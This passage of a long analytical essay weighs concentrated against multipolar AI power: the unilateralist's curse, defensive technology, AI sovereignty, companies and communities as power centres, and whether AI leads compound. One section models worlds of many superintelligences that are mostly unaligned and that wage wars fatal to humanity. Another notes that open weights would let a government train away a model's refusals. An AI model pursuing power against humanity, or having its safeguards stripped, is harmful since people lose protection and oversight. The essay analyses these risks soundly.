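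Finally, nobody knows *p*, or how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. In the table's third row, halving the number of holders would cut the yearly risk from 63 to 39 per cent, but Bostrom thinks halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, or a billion, and halving the number of attackers matters only if the original number was just enough to cause devastation.

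The same arithmetic applies to decisions to release a model. Suppose ten well-meaning companies each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one releases its model. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the *unilateralist's curse*. A common authority would remove it by making one decision for everybody, but nobody could correct that decision if it were wrong.

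### Whether defence could make wide distribution safe

Buterin accepts that putting dangerous capabilities in many hands is a problem, but he would rather make attacks fail than reduce the number of people who could attempt them. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) he calls this approach *d/acc*, where the d stands for "defensive", among other things. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect without giving anyone power over others, such as air filters that remove viruses, faster vaccines, and software with far fewer security holes.

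If such defences stopped 99 attacks out of 100, a million holders would be no more dangerous than ten states, as the last row of the table shows. Unlike a world authority, defence also doesn't need everyone's consent. A country that cleans the air in its schools and offices is safer whatever its neighbours do, while a treaty to monitor every laboratory can fail because one government refuses.

Bostrom recommends a similar approach, *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. But he doesn't think this is enough by itself. There may never be a good defence against a nuclear explosion, and for some inventions the attacker may keep the advantage however far technology advances.

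Defences also take time to reach people. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Defences can also fail everywhere at once, because a new pathogen that gets past the filters does so for every attacker who has the recipe. Stopping 99 attacks out of 100 may mean stopping all of them until somebody finds the exception. Buterin's reply is therefore most convincing for software, where a company can send a fix to every customer overnight, and least convincing for weapons that nobody knows how to block.

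### If each AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend a world of many powers in which the powers are AI systems. They spend most of their paper modeling whether the first such system could attack before the others could defend themselves, but they begin by asking which outcome would be better for people.

Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. People might also have influence in a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

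This works only if it is enough for a tenth of the systems to be aligned. The table shows the chance that enough systems are aligned, assuming each has an independent 10 per cent chance.

| Share that must be aligned for people to be safe | One AI | Ten AIs | A hundred AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 10% | 7% | practically none |

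A large population of AIs makes the aligned share more predictable. This helps people if they need one advocate in twenty, but is very bad for them if they need one in five, in which case relying on a single AI is safer than relying on a hundred.

The comparison with small states does not settle how large a share of power people would need, because that depends on how the rest is divided. In Niou, Ordeshook and Rose's model, a small state is safe only if some coalition needs it to win. If two unaligned systems have 45 per cent of the power each, an aligned one with 10 per cent can give either of them a majority. If they have 60 and 30 per cent, the larger can win without help and the smaller can't win even with it, so neither has any reason to preserve the aligned system.

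Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world of many AIs, but they raise the danger of lasting conflict, in which humanity could be a "civilian casualty" of wars between AI systems. Suppose that such a world is otherwise perfectly safe, but that each year it has a 2 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone. After 114 years, humanity's chance of having survived falls below 10 per cent. With a single AI, people run the risk only once, provided that an aligned AI stays aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if persistent conflict is likely enough, a single AI may be safer.

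Correlated failure is a more serious problem, because the law of large numbers applies only if the chances are at least partly independent. Developers use similar data and methods, and their models already tend to give similar answers. If one shared method determines whether they are all aligned, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them are and a 90 per cent chance that none is. Ten AIs are then no more likely than one to include an ally, and they may also fight. If there is an even chance that the method is shared, the chance of at least one aligned system in ten is 38 per cent, well below the 65 per cent in the table. The argument therefore supports building systems in really different ways, but gives little reason to want many copies or close variants of the same one.

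### The objection from permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that creating a world government to prevent catastrophes could lead to a greater catastrophe. Writing on Econlib in 2008, he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though he acknowledged that this was a guess. His figure allows for the possibility that no world government ever forms, so the risk from one that did form would be higher. If there is an even chance that one forms in that time, his figure implies a 10 per cent chance that it would become a lasting tyranny.

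Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last very long. Some lost wars, as Nazi Germany did. Others softened when the ruler died. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on Caplan's account.

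A world government could not be defeated by a foreign army, because there would be none. A ruler's successors would also be less likely to reform it. Successors in Moscow and Beijing could see that freer countries were richer, and so could their subjects. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out that a global regime would face no such example. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people could no longer escape bad policies by moving abroad, as Louis XIV's Protestant subjects did. If the ruler were an AI, or relied on one to enforce his wishes after his death, there might be no real succession.

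Bostrom concedes most of this. He writes that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket", and that building a worldwide surveillance system creates a risk of tyranny even if its builders never mean to abuse it. He suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it. A carefully built system might also keep frightened governments from hastily building a worse one in a crisis. He doesn't reach an overall conclusion about whether the protection is worth the danger.

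He also asks for less than a full world government. The authority would need to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave schools, taxes and religion alone. But it would have to be stronger than any state that might defy it, and a body that can disarm every government can probably take over their schools and taxes too. If its members keep enough force to prevent that, they can also resist disarmament.

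### What a singleton could keep stable

A singleton could be very good at preventing major war, since it could stop anyone else from raising an army able to challenge it. A strong central government is not enough. In the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, probably at least 20 million people died inside the Chinese empire, whose government could not suppress the rebels for over a decade. Bostrom warns, however, of the costs of creating a singleton by force while other strong powers exist, and those powers might start a preventive war if they saw one forming.

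Whether many different values survive under a singleton depends on what kind of singleton it is. A world republic could protect many ways of life, including some that free competition would eliminate, while a dictatorship could ban all but one. If a singleton formed because everyone had come to hold the same basic values, most of the plurality would already have disappeared without any ban.

Survival of powers is impossible under a singleton by definition, because an authority that any government could defy without consequence would not be a singleton. Countries might keep their borders and parliaments, as Virginia has kept its own legislature and courts. But Virginia tried to leave the United States in 1861 and could not. A looser treaty that states could defy would leave them independent, but for the same reason it could not guarantee that they would all give up a weapon that gave an advantage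 to whoever used it first.

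## States, firms, communities or individuals as the poles

Theories of the balance of power and of preventive war treat states as the actors. Many supporters of open weights think instead of actors such as a start-up, a university, a language community or a person with a computer at home. Any of these could be a pole if it could refuse the strongest actor's demands and keep going. To do that with AI, it would need a model that nobody can withdraw, enough computing power to run it, the ability to train a successor, and some protection from coercion.

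An open-weights release gives an actor the model and a little help in building its successor, but no chips or protection. How much the release helps an actor become a pole therefore depends mostly on what that actor already has.

| Possible pole | Computing power | Ability to train a successor | Protection from coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle power, such as Japan | Can buy a good deal, mostly from abroad | Some, well behind the leaders | Its own forces, laws and allies |
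| Frontier AI company | Enormous | Yes | The courts of its home country |
| Community | Whatever a university, donor or government provides | Usually only by adapting someone else's model | Whatever its government allows |
| Individual | A home computer or two | No | The same legal rights as the neighbours |

### States and AI sovereignty

Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world bipolar. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of large groups of linked AI chips), China had 15 per cent, and everybody else had about 10 per cent. The middle powers, which for Segal include the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, would like to depend less on Washington and Beijing. *AI sovereignty* is a country's attempt to control its own AI "stack", from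 the electricity and chips to the data centres and models.

Dependence on a foreign AI supplier can become a problem overnight. According to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. The controls were brief, but foreign customers had no say in how long they would last. If Anthropic had already published the models' weights, the controls could not have affected the copies that people abroad had downloaded.

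Running the copies is harder but manageable for a rich country. American companies design most of the best chips, so the US government can also block their export. The data centres need defending too. Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, reports that in early 2026 Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf Arab states, partly to undermine those states' plans to build their economies around AI.

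The greatest difficulty is training a successor. Segal thinks it is unclear whether sovereignty is "more than a pipe dream" for middle powers, let alone for poorer countries. If the best models keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI systems begin to improve AI, he expects middle powers will never catch up.

Chatham House is more hopeful, though it admits its forecast is speculative. It divides the competition into a race to build the most advanced models, a race to spread AI through the economy, and a race to find uses for it. Investors may lose patience with the cost of the first. Effort might then shift to cheaper open models that are good enough for most purposes, and smaller countries could do well in the other two races. Rearmament may also help them, since Silicon Valley grew with the support of Cold War military contracts, and governments are again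 spending heavily on defence technology.

Segal and Chatham House disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Chatham House describes a market, which it calls multipolar when one or two actors can no longer dominate it, and deliberately leaves out the systems' usefulness in battle. South Korea could have thriving AI companies and still be unable to refuse a serious demand from China or the United States, while France could refuse one whatever the state of its data centres, because it has nuclear weapons.

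If computing power were the only kind of power, the middle powers would be in a very weak position. With 75 per cent of the total, the United States could beat all the others combined, so by Niou, Ordeshook and Rose's test no other country, including China, would be essential. The rest of the world would have to triple its combined capacity to draw level, even if the United States built nothing more. Publishing a model doesn't change these shares, though it may make a given amount of computing power more useful.

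Sovereignty also has drawbacks. A country that insists on domestic suppliers may get worse software, which Chatham House calls a "sovereignty premium". It may also lose some protection against attack. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which investigators traced to Russian proxies, hit Ukraine, did an estimated $10 billion of damage around the world and harmed Russian companies too. Countries hold back from such attacks partly because they fear harming themselves, and that fear weakens as they stop sharing the same systems. A policy that helps independent powers survive can therefore make them slightly more willing to attack each other.

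### Who gains when many actors develop AI

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe eight possible futures after the arrival of AGI. They drew on published work and 26 interviews, and chose futures that would have large effects, whether or not they were likely. The futures differ in who ends up stronger and in whether several actors develop AGI or one actor leads.

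| Result | Several developers | One leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing, a war |

All four results are possible with several developers, and much depends on how far chips and models spread beyond them. In the coalition scenario, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the Americans and their allies keep their rivals short of chips, and defensive uses match offensive ones. In Cold War 2, AGI remains so expensive that only the United States and China can really compete, and the American advantage disappears. In the Corked Bottle, an accident frightens governments into a treaty, which both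 superpowers quietly evade.

The Wild Frontier is the scenario closest to what critics of open weights fear. Chips are easy to get, and powerful models spread because people publish or steal them, or because they are cheap to make. Companies automate jobs very quickly, criminals and political radicals get capable systems, and careless developers release dangerous ones. Governments have to deal with all of this at once. The United States and its adversaries both weaken, and power passes to a much larger number of smaller actors.

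RAND wrote for American policymakers, so it judges each scenario by what happens to the United States and its rivals. None of the eight ends with several independent middle powers rising. Europe and Japan do best in the coalition, where they share in the gains as junior partners and help to keep the technology from others. In the Wild Frontier, a middle power can have all the AI it wants, but so can its smugglers and separatists. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and another team might have imagined one in which a middle power such as Brazil does better. They suggest that a middle power should want the technology to spread far enough to reach it but not much further, which is roughly what each nuclear power has wanted for nuclear weapons.

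### Firms and the technopolar thesis

Segal thinks the leading AI companies have become geopolitical actors in their own right. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies understand their models better than regulators do, and they can cut a weak state off from models or computing power during a tax dispute. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who wrote that technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. Bremmer calls a world in which companies rival states *technopolar*.

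The usual reply is that every company keeps its staff, money and machines on some state's territory. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech ten days earlier. Segal himself has little doubt that the Communist Party commands China's technology companies. American companies have more room to refuse their government's demands, and two disputes in 2026 tested how much.

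One of them was between companies. Cursor is a program for writing software with AI, and its users can choose between models from several developers. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion. On 28 August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it meant to stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's contract let it cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken them before.

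Michael Truell, a founder of Cursor, complained that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But he also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, and *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (Engadget, 2026) quotes a founder of Anthropic promising to keep supplying its Claude models. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts, though *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) explains that this would not have restored some features, such as automatic completion and background agents.

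OpenAI let the deadline pass without withdrawing its models, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement, described in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, now called Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gets newer ones, under stricter rules for using the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the price.

Cursor could negotiate because it had other suppliers and a very rich owner. A small company that had built its whole product on OpenAI's models would have had eleven weeks to rebuild it. Open weights would have let such a company keep the models it was already using. But OpenAI had also refused to provide future models, and customers in this business expect the newest one, so keeping the old models would have helped only temporarily.

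The other dispute was between a company, Anthropic, and the US government. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, it began when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and on 3 March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The designation bars Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's systems and from what contractors supply to it. Meanwhile, according to Segal, the American military was using Claude to support its operations in Iran.

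Anthropic sued in two courts over its designation as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation under one of the laws "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law does not require the supplier to have bad motives (Steptoe, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*), and the majority thought the government only had to show that its judgement was reasonable.

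The case was still unsettled in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The exclusion stands in the meantime. Seventeen former national security officials have warned that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that falls out of favour.

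This is awkward evidence for both sides of the technopolar argument. The government hurt Anthropic but did not make it change its terms. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But Harris and Cho note a surge in the public's use of Claude, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in one of the largest offerings ever. A pole in the strict sense would not need its opponent's courts, however, and Anthropic could refuse largely because American law lets a company sue the government and stay in business while it waits for the verdict.

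The appeals court's reasoning also bears on open weights. The judges accepted that Claude was "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that the company could interfere with its version after delivery, but the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The Pentagon also worried that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The strongest military in the world therefore had the same complaint as a small foreign ministry, that a supplier who keeps some control over a product can use it.

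If Claude's weights had been open, the Pentagon would not have needed to negotiate with Anthropic. Its engineers could have run the model on their own machines and trained away the refusals, and Anthropic could at most have sued over the licence. Openness would have strengthened a government against a company in this case, although people often expect it to weaken governments. A developer that publishes its best model gives up most of its power to refuse anyone, including its own government.

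### Communities and public models

In *Plurality* (2024), written with many volunteers, the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue for communities. They view people as members of many overlapping groups and reject the picture of society as a state on one side and a mass of separate individuals on the other. They want technology that helps these groups work together while remaining different.

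One example is Polis, a website where people write short statements about a dispute and vote on each other's statements but can't reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that get support in every group. Taiwan used it in 2015 during a dispute between taxi drivers and Uber's supporters, and found a good deal of agreement on matters such as passenger insurance.

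Weyl and Tang also favour *quadratic voting*, in which the number of credits a person spends is the square of the number of votes they cast. One vote takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. Suppose 60 people would mildly prefer to close a minority-language school and 40 care a great deal about keeping it. If each of the 60 spends one credit and each of the 40 spends four, the school survives by 80 votes to 60. Under the usual rule of one vote each, it would close by 60 votes to 40.

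These methods give a group influence but no force. Somebody still has to organise the vote and respect the result, as the government did in Taiwan. Communities also overlap, which makes them strange candidates for poles. A Catholic nurse who speaks Catalan belongs to at least three, and none can order her to fight the other two. This lack of command is good for peace, but it also leaves a community unable to hold out against a government that threatens its members.

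A community that wants AI to reflect its own language and customs has good reason to avoid hosted models, because the provider can retire them. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 and o3 on its developer service on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) points out that every version a customer has fine-tuned stops working on the same day. A trade union that had fine-tuned GPT-5 on its own rules and vocabulary would have to pay to start again with another model. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists similar dates at Anthropic and Google, and notes that nobody can retire an open model on the user's own server.

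Few communities can train a model from scratch, but public bodies sometimes do it for them. In September 2025, two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released the model Apertus, along with its code and the means to reconstruct its training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than a thousand languages, including Romansh, which has only some tens of thousands of speakers. Romansh speakers could not have paid for the training themselves, because it took thousands of specialised chips in a public supercomputer.

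AI Singapore, which the Singaporean government funds, took a cheaper route. It trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch, but built later ones on open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Nobody can take away the finished versions, but the quality of the next one depends partly on what those companies choose to publish. It will probably also inherit some of their models' behaviour, as adapted models tend to.

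Apertus is much closer than the other project to being able to train a successor, as long as Swiss taxpayers keep funding it. Neither project belongs to a community that might need protection from its own government. Switzerland has generally treated its linguistic minorities well, but a Kurdish party in conflict with the Turkish government could hardly rely on a Turkish national model. A foreign company's open weights may be safer for such a group than a public model at home, because the government controls neither the developer nor the group's copy, though it can still arrest the people who run the model.

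### Individuals and what they can run at home

Buterin wants every person to have several backup options, so that losing one service or quarrelling with one company leaves nobody helpless. This is a modest kind of independence, in which a person can leave any particular supplier. Competition between hosted services can provide some of it even without open weights.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay, gives individuals a more ambitious role. Each person would have an AI *fiduciary*, an agent that must act in that person's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. It would constantly look for useful deals, negotiate them with other people's agents, and help enforce them. The essay argues that making bargaining this easy could solve many problems that people now think require a central authority.

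Enforcement is the hardest part, and the essay's answer, taken from work by Critch and others, is to let the agents read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, two players who can't trust each other both choose hostility and get 1 each. If each instead sends a program that cooperates only when it can prove that the other will cooperate too, they get 3 each. A cheat gains nothing against such a program, which can't prove that the cheat will cooperate and so doesn't cooperate either. But nobody can yet work out how a large language model will behave from its billions of parameters. Each side would also need proof that the code it was shown was the code actually running.

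The essay adds three worries to the usual ones about a single organisation controlling AI: such an organisation would attract ruthless people, be a tempting target and have fewer outsiders looking for its mistakes. The essay doesn't claim to settle whether concentrated or dispersed AI is more dangerous.

An AI agent with a fiduciary duty to its user also has to serve the company whose server it runs on. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, partly to free computing power for newer models. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes users who find the loss painful, though most of them are losing a favourite writing companion. Someone whose agent had been negotiating her rent and answering her doctor would have more to lose, and might sensibly want an agent that runs at home.

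Memory is the main limit on what she can run there. Nvidia's RTX 5090, one of the best consumer graphics cards, has 32 gigabytes. If each parameter takes half a byte, a common degree of compression, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes and fits comfortably. A model with 70 billion needs 35 gigabytes, which is too much for the card. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, which would fill sixteen of these cards. The weights are free, but most people could not run them at home.

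Frontier companies keep the size of their best models secret, but they run them in data centres with many thousands of chips, each with more memory than a home graphics card. They can therefore run better models than a household can, and many more copies at once. Compressing models to fit on home hardware doesn't close this gap. According to Chatham House, the large American technology companies invested over $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025.

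Training is even further out of reach. By a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training a model like the larger Apertus takes about 6.3 trillion trillion operations. A home graphics card performing 100 trillion useful operations a second would need about 2,000 years. Its owner could fine-tune a small model over a weekend, but would have to wait for someone else to publish a really new one.

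Open weights can give an individual a capable adviser that nobody can take away or secretly alter, which is valuable, especially to journalists and dissidents. But having this adviser doesn't let someone refuse a demand from the police, and if they have to bargain with a bank, the bank will probably have a better agent.

### Poles inside other poles

Individuals belong to communities, communities live in states, and companies operate under state laws. A balance at one of these levels can exist alongside a monopoly at another. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let the princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism. Neither camp could dictate to the other, and the arrangement mostly kept the peace between them for about sixty years. But inside most territories, the prince chose one faith for everyone, and subjects who disagreed had to conform or leave.

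AI sovereignty could produce something similar. Fifty governments might each have a national model that no foreigner could switch off, and each might discourage or forbid every other model at home. Chatham House expects governments to favour domestic suppliers, and thinks some may penalise companies that depend on foreign ones. This would be a great success if the poles are states, but a religious minority in one of those countries would have less choice than when two American companies supplied everybody.

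Open weights make such a monopoly harder to keep, because people can hold copies that their government didn't choose. But strength at the lower level can also endanger the level above. Until 1495, a German nobleman could lawfully declare a feud against an enemy and burn his villages. Such noblemen were more independent than almost anyone is today, and the villagers were much less safe. States lose power in much the same way in RAND's Wild Frontier, where they have to fight capable criminals and militants on many fronts and have fewer resources left for anything else.

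The weakening of states matters even to people who have no fondness for them. The police who stop one citizen from killing another and the governments that negotiate arms treaties are both easier to weaken than to replace. A government that has lost control of its territory can't make a believable promise to its neighbours about what will happen there. If a militia in one country attacks a power station in another, the second country's government may hold the first responsible, which could lead to a war that neither wanted.

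Strong companies can also upset a balance between states. Suppose three states have 120, 130 and 50 units of power. Any two outweigh the third, so all three are essential. Now suppose half of the first state's power depends on a company's AI, and the company withdraws it in a dispute over how the army may use it. The states then have 60, 130 and 50 units, so the second holds more than half of the total and can conquer the other two.

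The first state's government could prevent this by taking control of the company beforehand. This would protect the balance between states, but it would destroy the balance at home. The government could also use an open model that no company can withdraw. That would be safer if the model were nearly as good, but the state's rivals could use it too. Segal hopes instead for a "productive and predictable" balance between governments and AI firms, which he thinks the United States lacks.

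Taiwan's experiments with Polis and quadratic voting depend on all of these levels. The communities that take part have influence because an elected government chose to listen to them. The government can do so because Taiwan governs itself, and whether it continues to govern itself depends largely on China and the United States.

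## Whether an early lead in AI grows or shrinks

Taiwan would be in a very different position if either China or the United States pulled far ahead of the other in AI, and most of the other arrangements described so far would also change greatly if one actor gained such a lead. A balance of power can't survive if one state's lead grows until it outweighs everyone else. A growing lead also gives the state falling behind a motive for preventive war. The strategy-stealing argument depends on every group having AI about as good as the best. Many people who expect a singleton do so because they think whoever builds very capable AI first will keep pulling away.

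If leads tend to shrink, most of these worries are smaller. Followers would catch up whether or not anyone published model weights, and publication would mainly affect how soon. So two people who define stability the same way can still disagree about openness because they disagree about whether the lead will grow or shrink.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose a leader has resources of 2 and a follower has 1. If both grow by 10 per cent a period, the gap between them widens from 1 to about 2.6 in ten periods, but the leader still has two thirds of the total because equal percentage growth doesn't change anyone's share.

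Now suppose each side's growth rate is 10 per cent times the square root of its resources, so growth speeds up with size. The leader starts out growing by 14.1 per cent and the follower by 10 per cent.

| Periods | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 10 | 13.3 | 3.4 | 80% |
| 15 | 115 | 9.2 | 93% |

The follower keeps getting richer and ends up with nine times what it started with, but it still becomes almost irrelevant. Most of the rise in the leader's share comes late, and in the first five periods the rise is so slow that people could easily dismiss it.

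Copying can keep a lead from growing. Suppose it lets the follower gain a fixed fraction of the gap each period, while the leader loses nothing. If the leader is twice the follower's size, the gap equals the follower's size. At the start, the follower needs an extra 4.1 per cent of growth to keep that ratio, so it must gain 4.1 per cent of the gap. Once the two have grown to 8 and 4, they grow by 28.3 and 20 per cent without copying, and the follower must gain 8.3 per cent of the gap. At 200 and 100, it must gain 41 per cent. A constant rate of copying therefore keeps the ratio from widening for a while, but eventually becomes too slow. Copying would have to speed up along with growth, and people disagree about whether it would.

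### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone. Today a rich country can't quickly turn its money into more workers. With AGI and good robots it could, and the new labour would produce more output to invest in still more labour. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, as in the table. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

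Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade extensively grow more or less as one economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it cut itself off while other countries had the same technology and kept trading with each other, it would be the smaller bloc and would fall behind. So a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

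Davidson thinks AI could give the United States more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (The US share is about 25 per cent, so it cannot rise eightfold, but if American output rose from one third of everyone else's to eight thirds, its share would be 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

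No country makes everything it needs, however. For example, the machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML. If a sudden end to trade cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover. Davidson thinks a gradual separation or a trade deal on the leader's terms is more plausible.

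Davidson takes copying much more seriously. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. He thinks that even the chart in the announcement, which showed performance improving with more computing power, made such models much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their models on the leader's outputs and take its robots apart to copy them.

The leader's own companies would help spread the technology, because AI is worth most when it works alongside people and machines, and most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries. In Davidson's example, workers in Germany follow an American AI's instructions to build better robots with the machines they already have. Germany then has the new robots and the factories that will build the next ones.

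A government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose a lot of money and perhaps their customers. Davidson thinks a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to stop diffusion, but he is unsure whether any country would. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that wants to leave authoritarian countries behind. Its members might worry about which of them would be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might reassure the members.

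Copying may also be too slow for rivals to catch up. Suppose AI systems in the leading country develop technology a hundred times faster than people can, and its rivals have nothing comparable. A six-month lead would then equal about fifty years of ordinary progress. Foreign engineers would still need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also be harder, since no human employee would know the secrets.

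How fast rivals can copy the leader's inventions depends on what AI they have. If they can rent the leader's systems, or have their own that are nearly as good, copying should speed up along with invention, because it is usually easier to design something with an example in front of you. If their AI is six months behind, they will copy much faster than people do now, though perhaps not fast enough to keep up. A company that both invents products and rents out AI might also bar foreign customers from using the AI to copy its products.

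Expanding into space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output claimed 90 per cent of the remaining energy, its rivals could learn all of its technology and still never catch up. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the solar system.

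Davidson thinks even a single company might outgrow the world, though he considers it unlikely. The company would need more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, possibly before any rival matched its AI. But Davidson expects capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would need nine years. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if the AI had first greatly improved its own software.

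### When a small lead becomes a large one

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two blocs, one of which starts ahead, to find out when imitation shrinks the lead and when the lead makes itself larger. He cites Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who argued in 2019 that one actor could gain a decisive advantage even if technology advanced gradually.

The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income buys more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's technology, and the leader runs out of new places to use AI.

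The simplest version assumes that hardware is plentiful. Suppose that the gaps in quality and use would each shrink by 20 per cent a year if left alone, but that each also adds 30 per cent of its own size to the other every year. If the two gaps are equal, both grow by 10 per cent a year. Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms, so a twofold advantage in quality would become more than a hundredfold in twenty years. If each gap added only 10 per cent of its size to the other, the same twofold advantage would shrink to a lead of about 10 per cent over that period.

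When neither gap feeds on itself, the lead grows if the product of the rates at which each gap widens the other (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is greater than the product of the rates at which the gaps shrink (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). So a lead can grow even if AI never directly speeds up AI research and the follower keeps copying. A hardware shortage slows this growth, but it can also protect the leader, who has more money to spend on chips.

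Nobody knows the real rates, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with rates drawn at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about 21 per cent of them. In 28 per cent, the lead reinforced itself but stayed modest, and the leader was on average about 30 per cent richer after twenty years. In the other 51 per cent, the leader became at least a hundred times richer. A longer head start made the large gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

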